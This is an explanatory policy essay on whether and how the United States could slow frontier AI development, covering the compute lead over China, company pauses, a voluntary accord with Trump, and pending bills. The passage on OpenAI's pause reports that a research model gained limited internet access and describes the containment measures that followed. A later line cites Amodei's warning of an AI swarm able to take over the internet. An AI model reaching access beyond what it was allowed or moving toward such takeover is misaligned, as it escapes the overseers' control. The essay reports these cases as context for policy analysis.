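China's dependence on American technology matters more than its statements if the United States slows down alone. American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that this should give them a lead of about 13 months, half of which Chinese developers recover through distillation, or training on the outputs of American models. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months, and an American company that gave up half its computing power would lose only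 about that much. If companies instead waited longer to release new models, Chinese developers would have nothing new to learn from during the delay, and the gap might not shrink at all. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

Amodei's condition that democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead assumes that China would keep its present pace. If China's progress depends partly on America's, the United States can slow by more than its lead without falling behind. But estimates of this dependence are uncertain, and a long slowdown would give China time to build its own chips.

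Zilan Qian doubts that any lead will feel large enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. She predicts that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, has said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead" and that "every month counts". An official who reasons that way would still say that every month counts if the lead were 18 months.

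### How much anyone has slowed so far

Very few companies would have to agree at first. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto says OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier, though Google has since released four Gemini 4 models in about a month. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all welcomed Amodei's plan. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan describe an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of the leading American companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

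Some companies have gone beyond endorsements. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, 2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains frontier models without any live internet connection, and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

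OpenAI paused without any promise from its rivals, so competition does not make stopping impossible. But the pause lasted only days, while the company fixed a particular fault. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google was releasing new models when that delay began, so "others will not stop" is partly true within the United States. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies agree on shared safety standards.

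On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives, including Huang and Amodei, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. It sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI and cannot be enforced in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Congress could bind all the American companies at once, which would remove each one's fear of the others. As of 4 December 2026 it had passed none of the main proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

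| Proposal | Sponsor or status | Bearing on speed |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

A fourth bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would go much further by permanently outlawing superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September.

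Of the three proposals in the table, only the SAFE AI Act would directly slow models that companies have not yet built. MONITOR would govern release, so a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which improves the chances of a strong law, but Trump would still have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. Amodei wrote in September that a swarm capable of taking over the internet might be six to twelve months away. If he is right, any slowdown before then will have to be voluntary.
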